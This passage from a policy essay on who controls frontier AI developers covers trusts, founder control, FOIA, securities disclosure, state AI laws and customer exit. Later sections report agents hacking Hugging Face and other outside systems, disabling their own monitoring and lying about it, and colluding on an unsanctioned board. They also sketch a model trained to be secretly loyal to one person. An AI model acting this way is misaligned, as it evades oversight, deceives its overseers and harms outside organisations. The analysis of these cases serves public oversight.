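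The trust is less secure than this suggests, because shareholders can change its rules. The 2023 design let a large enough majority do so without the trustees' consent, partly because the arrangement was experimental. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before Anthropic's S-1 filing, criticized the company for not publishing the details and said that shareholders could apparently abolish the trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thought the trust looked designed for good corporate governance in general, not for AI safety.

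In a dispute over Amodei's conduct, the outcome might depend on the staff. The trust's directors could remove him before shareholders could respond, since a board can meet within a day and a shareholder vote usually takes weeks. The founders could then try to assemble the votes to weaken the trust and bring him back. Employees own a lot of stock, and many joined because they trusted the founders. If the founders were divided or had lost the employees' confidence, the trust would be in a much stronger position. The trust has never publicly opposed the founders, so nobody knows whether it would.

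### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation and still has the final say over the company. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities in those states. They agreed only after OpenAI made concessions. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the conversion, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

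OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the OpenAI Foundation control of the company's board through a special class of stock, Class N. The foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors and can also remove them. The agreement does not call the removal power "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director, but only the foundation could choose the replacement. Investors such as Microsoft therefore cannot install their own board, however much stock they own.

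According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation also has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. On those matters, the company's directors have to put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests. The foundation's powers go further than those of Anthropic's trust, which influences such decisions only through the directors it picks. The power to halt releases is less of a check on a model that the company uses only in-house, although the foundation's approval rights might cover that use too.

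The main weakness is that the same people sat on both boards. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, were also directors of the company, so to overrule the company they would have had to overrule themselves. The agreements require the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the head of the safety committee. Directors who sit on both boards could still outvote them.

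Legal power over a chief executive can be hard to use. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

The foundation's control lasts only while it holds its Class N stock, which it can give up. Shareholders cannot take the stock away by vote, though Anthropic's shareholders could weaken its trust that way. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so an attorney general is the main outsider who can hold them to the charitable mission. Having an elected official who can go to court on the public's behalf without owning shares is an unusual advantage, but this check works only if the official is willing to act. As of September 2026, OpenAI's first progress report had not yet appeared but was due soon (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

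### What happens to companies that founders control

Economists have studied dual-class companies mainly to find out whether ordinary shareholders lose money. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, which made up about 6 percent of listed companies. On average, insiders had about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the equity. Because these percentages differed, the economists could estimate the effects of votes and equity separately, which is impossible when every share has one vote.

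Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders owned more of the equity, and worth less when insiders had more of the votes. This fits the idea that insiders with a large stake in the profits run a company carefully, while insiders with secure control face less pressure to do so. Founders do not choose their share structure at random, so a second set of estimates used facts about each company that probably affected that choice but not the company's later value, such as whether it was named after a person. These estimates were similar but less certain.

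Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) that as the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity widened, chief executives received more pay and companies made worse acquisitions. Investors also put a lower value on the cash those companies held, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, 2018) matched dual-class companies with similar companies that had one vote per share and followed both after they listed. On average, investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but the advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years. A founder's vision may be most valuable while a company is young, and being unable to replace the founder may do more harm later.

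These studies measure value to investors, which is a poor guide to public harm. A company that used AI to dominate its rivals or its government might be an excellent investment. The sample also includes newspapers, cable companies and family businesses, none of which could gain the kind of power that AGI might give. The most relevant finding for AGI is that insiders whom nobody could dismiss used their position for their own benefit, and did so more when they bore less of the cost.

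Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explain why founders with dual-class stock rarely give up control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). If a new leader would make a company worth $50 billion more, a founder with 40 percent of the equity would gain $20 billion by stepping aside, and a founder with 10 percent would gain $5 billion. The second founder will stay if control is worth more than $5 billion to them personally, even though shareholders as a whole would miss out on $50 billion. Founders can also sell equity over time while keeping their voting majority, which further reduces what they would gain by stepping aside.

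AGI would give founders more reason to keep control. Control of the most powerful technology in the world could be worth far more to a founder than control of a newspaper. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, so they would also gain little from a higher share price. The pledge reduces the temptation to put profit before safety, but it also removes a financial reason to hand over to someone better. An elected leader who abuses power at least risks losing office, whereas a founder with a majority of the votes has little to fear from shareholders beyond a fall in the share price.

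### Protecting a mission from investors

The usual defence of founder control is that it lets a company ignore investors who want quick profits. Meta's board made this argument when it opposed equal voting rights for shareholders in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that technology companies generally defend dual-class shares this way, while critics say they make founders less accountable.

The argument is stronger for AI safety than for most products, because caution can be expensive. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue by keeping its limits on military use, and gave up sales by restricting Mythos. A company with dispersed owners might have done the same, but its directors would have had to worry about an investor like Engine No. 1 campaigning to replace them.

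Founder control protects a founder's bad decisions as well as the good ones, though, and investors cannot remove the founder and keep the protection. The votes that would let a cautious founder delay a dangerous model would also let a reckless one release it, and would protect a founder who secretly trained the company's AI to be loyal to one person. The case for founder control therefore depends on a judgement about particular people, which has to remain correct for as long as they hold control.

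A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore a shareholder who wants faster growth, but still faces pressure from competitors with better models and suppliers with signed contracts. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

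### When founder control ends

A sunset clause ends founders' extra votes on a set date or after a particular event. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend. Investors have proposed that both Meta and Alphabet phase out the extra votes within about seven years (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). Cremers and his colleagues found that dual-class companies lose their early advantage after a similar period.

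None of the five companies has committed to a date for ending founder control. Musk's ten-vote shares become ordinary shares if he sells them, but not if he transfers them to relatives or to certain trusts. Anthropic's clause depends on how many founders stay, which is largely up to the founders.

Even a seven-year limit on founder control would be long for a company whose AI was improving quickly. It is nearly twice a presidential term, and a founder who gained a decisive lead in the second year would have five years to use it. The limit could instead take effect when the company's AI passed some measure of capability, such as doing most of its own research, which would fit the danger better than a date. But the company would know before anyone else that its AI had passed the mark, and the founder would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

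## What the public can learn about each holder

In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but the agency can refuse if the records are secret. Nobody outside a company has a general right to its records, but a company listed on a stock exchange has to publish regular reports. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have also had to publish some safety information.

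### Asking the government for its records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. This includes foreigners living abroad, who have few other rights against a government they cannot vote for. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances. It must release everything not covered by one of nine exemptions, including the harmless parts of a sensitive document. If it refuses, the requester can appeal to the head of the agency and then sue, and the agency must prove in court that an exemption applies.

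Agencies are often late in answering FOIA requests. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 financial year. At the end of that year 339,671 were overdue, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Simple requests took 49 days on average, and a quarter of complex ones took more than 100. The backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652, and the Pentagon took an average of 195 days to decide an appeal.

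Agencies also have fewer people to process FOIA requests. The 25 large agencies covered in OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lost 16 percent of their full-time FOIA staff in a year. Some agencies have tried to shrink the backlog by dropping requests. In August 2025 the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories, moved to discard requests made before October 2024 unless the requesters wrote in to say they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

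The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. Courts have ruled that it also does not cover the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. A president who ran an AGI effort from the White House could therefore withhold its records from the public while in office and for at least five years afterwards.

### What agencies can withhold

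Exemption 1 is one of three, out of nine in the Freedom of Information Act, that would matter most for a government AGI effort. It covers information that officials have properly classified under the president's executive order on secrecy, so the executive branch writes the criteria and applies them. Judges can inspect the documents, but they usually accept a plausible explanation of the harm that release would do.

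This exemption made up only 0.21 percent of all exemptions agencies cited in 2025, according to the Department of Justice. But 60 percent of all requests go to the Department of Homeland Security, largely from people who want their own immigration files, so the figure is a poor guide to how agencies would handle a request about military AI.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has classified it. Congress has passed no such law for AI. But another statute lets the Pentagon withhold technical data with military uses if exporting it requires a licence, and the weights of a Pentagon model might well qualify.

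Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold trade secrets and confidential business information that companies have given it. It would matter most if the government bought its AI from a private supplier, as the Pentagon does now.

An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA about its attempts to stop news organisations reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had such records. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency may give this answer, now called a Glomar response, if it can justify doing so. But in 2013 the same court rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because the president and other senior officials had already discussed them in public.

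An agency may answer requests for a few kinds of law-enforcement and intelligence records as if the records did not exist. Agencies used this power 75 times in 2025. Someone who asked about an unannounced government training run would most likely get a Glomar response instead, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist. Agencies give this response whether or not they have the records, so the person would learn nothing from it.

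### Company secrets in government files

FOIA applies to government agencies, so nobody can use it to demand records from Anthropic or Google. Its definition of an agency also includes corporations that the government owns or controls. Full nationalization might therefore bring an AI company's records under FOIA, subject to its exemptions, but soft nationalization probably would not.

Companies give agencies many documents as contractors or regulated businesses, and the public can request them from the agency. The Supreme Court made such requests much less useful in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual shops received from food stamps. For decades, courts had let agencies withhold this kind of information only if its release would cause the company "substantial competitive harm".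 The Court dropped that requirement, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show "Substantial Competitive Harm"* (2019) describes.

The Supreme Court struck down that test by 6 votes to 3. SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* explains that an agency can now withhold records that a company keeps secret if the agency has promised not to disclose them. AI companies keep almost everything about their models secret, so a company that supplies an agency mostly needs that promise to keep its records from the public. A 2016 amendment may still help requesters, because it requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding records. Lower courts have disagreed about what it means for business information.

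One argument for this secrecy is that companies might be more willing to give information to the government if they expect it to stay private, as the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests. Officials can only stop a dangerous project they know about, so the ruling may strengthen the government as a check on companies, but it weakens the public's ability to check either of them. Requesters can still get records, but they may have to sue, as The Intercept did to obtain records of AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon.

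### What companies have to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business, finances, owners and main risks. Anthropic built leading models for years before it filed one in October 2026, and outsiders then learned how its founders would keep control and how much it had promised to spend on computing power.

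After listing, a company publishes an annual report and three quarterly ones. It also has to report certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive or a serious cyberattack on the company, on a form called an 8-K, usually within four business days. It might have to report the theft of its model weights, but it usually would not have to report that its AI had attacked someone else's computers.

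Much of what a company has to disclose depends on whether it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court explained how to apply this to uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger sued. The court held that the importance of such an event depends on its probability and its size:

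importance of an uncertain event = probability that it happens × magnitude if it does

The court set no numerical threshold, and it measured magnitude by the event's effect on the company. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 0.5 percent chance that its next model will cause a $3 trillion disaster. The public's expected loss is $15 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion, or half a percent of the company's value. Investors might reasonably ignore a loss that small. Shareholders might expect no loss from the risk that executives will use the model to gain political power.

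A bigger company also has to disclose less under this test. An accident that costs $1 billion would be very important to investors in a $10 billion company, but it would be 0.03 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company. The companies most likely to gain a decisive lead can therefore leave the most out of their disclosures.

Even material facts can stay private, since the court noted in *Basic* that a company's silence is not misleading unless some rule requires it to speak. But a company cannot describe a danger as hypothetical once it has happened. Google found in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' personal data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

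Government secrecy overrides many of these duties. SEC rules forbid companies to put classified information in their filings, so a listed company doing secret work for the Pentagon can describe it only in general terms. Listed companies also normally have to keep accurate accounts and maintain internal financial controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 releases a company from liability for breaking these rules if it is cooperating with a national security agency on the written order of the agency's head, who needs authority from the president. Each order lasts a year unless the agency renews it. The agency has to report its orders to the congressional intelligence committees, but nobody has to tell investors. Section 13(b)(3) does not excuse fraud, but it could make secret payments between an agency and an AI company much harder to trace.

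Companies that have never sold shares to the public file almost nothing with the SEC, apart from a short notice when they raise money privately. They must start publishing reports once they have more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count toward either limit. A company can therefore grow very large on money from a few hundred rich investors without publishing these reports, though the investors may learn a lot about its plans under confidentiality agreements.

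### New disclosure laws for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to AI developers whether or not they are publicly traded. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers have to publish a report on each new model they release and a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They also have to give state officials regular summaries of the risks of models they use in-house.

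| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Deadline for reporting an incident | Does it cover governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and a yearly anonymous summary of incidents | Incident reports and summaries of in-house risks | 15 days | Not clearly |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | 72 hours | No |
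| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit | The same, plus less redacted audits on request | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, in stages since 2025 | A summary of the training data and a list of the most powerful models | Technical documents and incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Yes, except for military and national security uses |

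All three state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and none requires a public investigation of a serious AI incident. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on civil aviation accidents, although pilots can report near misses in confidence.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for its own safety framework. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #170*, calls the law "very light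 touch" and thinks the companies will mostly be assessing themselves. He would prefer minimum standards and government-certified auditors, but doubts that Illinois could run such a system.

New York has little experience enforcing its law. The office responsible got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Its website for registering developers opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law also requires a large developer without listed shares to tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

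The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of the most powerful models. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, so officials may hear of a training run before it ends. They must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can fine developers who ignore the Act's requirements, but it keeps most of what it learns confidential.

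### Who and what these laws leave out

A government laboratory has almost no duties under these laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a developer as a "person", and limit that word to individuals and nongovernmental bodies. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "person", so a state university might have to comply. A federal laboratory almost certainly would not, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government without its consent. The EU law covers public authorities, but not AI used only for defence or national security.

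The three state laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon therefore does not have to assess or report what might happen when the Pentagon uses it lawfully, and the executive branch largely decides for itself which uses are lawful.

Another gap is that the laws deal mostly with accidents and misuse by outsiders, and much less with abuse by the holder. All three define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. A chief executive who trained a model to be secretly loyal to them would probably not have to report it, since the model would be doing what the person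 in charge wanted. A government contractor whose model compiled secret files on the president's critics would probably not have to report that either.

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered court challenges to them. If those challenges succeeded and no federal law replaced the provisions struck down, companies would have fewer disclosure duties, while a government's duties would not change.

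### The same training run in three places

Suppose it is 2028, all the state laws are in force, and an American organisation starts a large training run in March. In June, staff using the new model in-house find that it has switched off the software that monitors it and lied about doing so. They also find that it can shut down an electricity grid. Managers keep using the model because it speeds up their research. Nobody outside has been harmed, and nobody leaks the story.

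| Date | State laboratory | Listed company | Unlisted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | Nothing; the money is in a secret budget | Total spending on computing, in quarterly reports | Nothing |
| June 2028 | Nothing | Nothing; state officials receive a confidential report | Nothing; state officials receive a confidential report |
| August 2028 | A refusal to confirm or deny, if someone has asked | A quarterly report, perhaps with a vague warning about AI risks | Nothing |
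| Early 2029 | Perhaps a decision on an appeal | An anonymous entry in state summaries, a redacted audit and an annual report | An anonymous entry in state summaries and a redacted audit |
| If the model is released | Whatever the government chooses to publish | A report that summarises its risk assessments | A report that summarises its risk assessments |

An outsider would learn very little in any of the three cases before early 2029, and by then the model might have helped to build its successor. If AI research were progressing quickly, the organisation's lead could already be decisive.

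The two companies differ less than their legal status suggests. Investors in the listed company would know more about its spending, but securities law would probably not make it describe the incident. Both would have to report the incident to officials in New York and Illinois within 72 hours and in California within 15 days, because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Those officials could share the reports with others in government.

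No law would require the state laboratory to tell anyone outside the executive branch about its work except, possibly, a few members of Congress. Someone who requested its records in June could expect a refusal in August and might not get a decision on an appeal until well into 2029. The government is normally supposed to declassify records after 25 years, but information that would help someone build or use weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

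This comparison favours companies, but it assumes that they obey the law. A manager could decide that the incident did not raise the risk of catastrophe, and no outsider would know enough to disagree. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company's employees may be the only people who could expose a false judgement, and the California and Illinois laws protect some of them if they do.

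### What came out in 2026

The public learned from a statement on OpenAI's website that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, as SBS News reported in *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* In August, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

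OpenAI published a lot more than the law clearly required. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests the damage came close to $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report it as a case of a model deceiving its developer, but only to officials. The company deserves some credit for publishing the cases, but the story would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI.

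Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI choose what to publish and when. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company had not disclosed the incident, confirming it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

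A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. People familiar with the Hugging Face investigation said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it was over, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Legal deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than a careful one.

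On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied it. The denial resembles the deception that California's law requires companies to report, although OpenAI could argue that it did not increase the risk of catastrophe. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps such reports secret.

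Foreign governments can be just as badly informed. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's law would have helped little, because it lets officials share incident reports with the federal government and state bodies but does not mention foreign governments. Delays like this make it hard for a government to check a company abroad.

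All three organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked were outsiders who could complain or investigate. A company might misuse a model internally for months without harming anyone outside, so the published cases probably give a better picture of accidents than of abuse.

A company's report about itself can mislead even when it contains no false statements. Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR, which saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, published its assessment in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR called the report "far from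 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anyone who read only the public report would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring. The public learned this only because Anthropic gave a critic access and the critic could publish an unflattering verdict. A company with something serious to hide could refuse that access, and the Illinois audits will not begin until 2028.

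Governments have some outside reviewers too. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has published reports on how the Pentagon plans, buys and staffs its AI, but they don't examine whether particular models are dangerous. Civilian agencies have to publish yearly lists of how they use AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to.

The Pentagon has been slower than OpenAI to explain a much worse event. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system in the campaign. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials have blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released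 its findings.

Armed forces have better reasons for secrecy than most companies, since an enemy could learn from an account of how they choose targets. But Exemption 1 would also let the Pentagon withhold embarrassing parts of the investigation, as long as officials had classified them and a judge accepted their reasons. FOIA has no exemption for embarrassment, and the executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, but outsiders who have not seen the documents can rarely show that officials did so.

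The companies involved have not given a full public account of the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Anthropic could not have published a full account because the Pentagon had the records.

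## Customers, investors and citizens who can leave

People who dislike how a company or government uses AI can stop dealing with it or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers exit by switching suppliers and citizens by emigrating, while complaints, protests and votes are forms of voice.

When dissatisfied people can easily leave, fewer may stay and complain. Hirschman began with Nigeria's state railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service moved to trucks instead of complaining, and losing them put little pressure on the railway because the government covered its losses. Leaving restrains an organisation only if the people who leave take something it needs.

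### What it costs to leave

| Who leaves | What it costs them | When it hurts the company or government |
|---|---|---|
| Customer changing AI supplier | Rebuilding tools, and perhaps using a weaker model | When the supplier needs the revenue |
| Shareholder selling | Very little if the company is listed | When the company needs to raise money |
| Investor selling government bonds | Very little | When the government needs to borrow |
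| Citizen emigrating | Job, home, friends, and finding a country that will accept them | When many people leave, or people with scarce skills |
| Company moving its headquarters abroad | Taxes, legal work and perhaps government permission | When the government loses tax revenue and control |
| Company moving its data centres abroad | Billions of dollars and several years | The same |

When a business changes AI supplier, most of the cost comes from what it has built around the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists connections to other software, access permissions, and prompts and tests tuned to one model. The startup Lindy nevertheless reportedly moved all its work from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

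Many businesses make leaving easier by using several models at once. In early 2025, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that four popular apps each divided their work among several models. In a survey of large companies reported in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 78 percent used OpenAI's models in their products or operations and 44 percent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 percent used both. But a product built around one model's particular features can depend on one supplier even when the market has several, as *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out.

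Customers who leave an AI developer can't take a closed model with them, because the developer keeps the weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying users within days after an outcry, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 5,463 posts in the campaign to keep it demanded more control over which model people could use. No competitor could sell these users GPT-4o, so they had little choice but to complain, and their complaints kept it available for about six more months.

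### Investors, citizens and companies on the move

When a shareholder sells, another investor buys the shares, so no money leaves the company. Selling lowers the share price, which makes raising money more expensive, but it does not threaten founders who hold most of the votes. Refusing to buy new shares is a stronger threat to AI companies, which need enormous sums for computing power. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that the Pentagon's measures could shake investors' confidence and make raising funds more expensive, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

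Investors can restrain governments too, sometimes much faster than voters can. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation four weeks later. In April 2025 President Trump paused most of his new tariffs after a sell-off in US government bonds. In both cases investors feared for their money, so they would have much less reason to sell if a government used AI to spy on its critics and still paid its debts.

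Emigration is the most burdensome form of exit and usually the least effective. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and those who give up their citizenship and move abroad lose constitutional protection against American surveillance.

Mass emigration can hurt a government. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman argued that for decades the loss of critics to West Germany had weakened opposition in the East. In 1989, however, so many people left at once that those who stayed began to protest. Obedient AI could make a government less vulnerable to both emigration and protest, because it would need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

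An AI company can move its legal home from one American state to another, as SpaceX did, but it stays under federal law. Leaving the country would be much harder. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of technology, which could include model weights, and American export law still applies to advanced chips in other countries. In November 2026 the government also restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, to stop China from using them indirectly, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies face a similar obstacle, because leading firms' use of foreign data centres or foreign capital could lead Beijing to tighten its control over them, according to the Cairo Review.

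### Why customers need a close rival

A customer gains by leaving a supplier when:

harm from staying > cost of switching + value lost by using a weaker model

Suppose a company gets $10 million a year of value from the best model, and switching would cost it $1 million, or $500,000 a year over two years. If the nearest rival's model is 95 percent as useful, the company would also lose $500,000 a year in value by leaving, so it will put up with price rises or worse terms that cost it up to $1 million a year. If the rival's model is only 40 percent as useful, the company will put up with up to $6.5 million a year.

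Customers who want a leading model are currently in a good position, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only weeks or months apart. Customers who want a model that nobody can take away need an open-weight one, and those lag further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that AISI had put that gap at four to seven months in August.

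The measured gap also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public questions.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index when Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, scored 60. If hacking ability improves at the pace AISI estimated, a customer who accepts a lag of six to seven months gets a model that can handle hacking tasks only about 40 percent as long as the leading model can.

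Open-weight models can protect customers who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they influence the market mainly because customers could credibly switch to them. The threat of switching is weaker if everyone wants to switch at once, because running a large model takes a lot of computing power. Within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, according to Taboga.

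### When there is only one supplier

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its customers have some protection, because ASML sells to only a few large chipmakers and depends almost as much on them. Chinese chipmakers have no such protection, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship them one of these machines. When a company is the only supplier of something essential, its home government can decide who gets it.

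A company that was the only supplier of AGI might not need its customers the way ASML does. It could stop selling the model and use it to compete with them, and would then lose very little if they left. It could also keep them from building a rival. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with hidden limits on the model's help with developing leading AI models. Researchers objected, including some who usually defend the company. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days, but kept them, according to The Next Web (2026). These critics won only disclosure even though they could switch to other models, so critics of a sole supplier would probably win less.

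A government can also use the law to stop customers from switching to a rival. A company can make a rival's product less attractive, but a government that ran the leading AGI effort could ban it. The Trump administration has considered the much milder step of requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report republished by ChinaTechNews. Airbnb, which uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, would have to post this on its website. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), as of October Washington was restricting what government bodies could buy, but had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist over claims that it had copied American models.

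### What customers did after the Pentagon dispute

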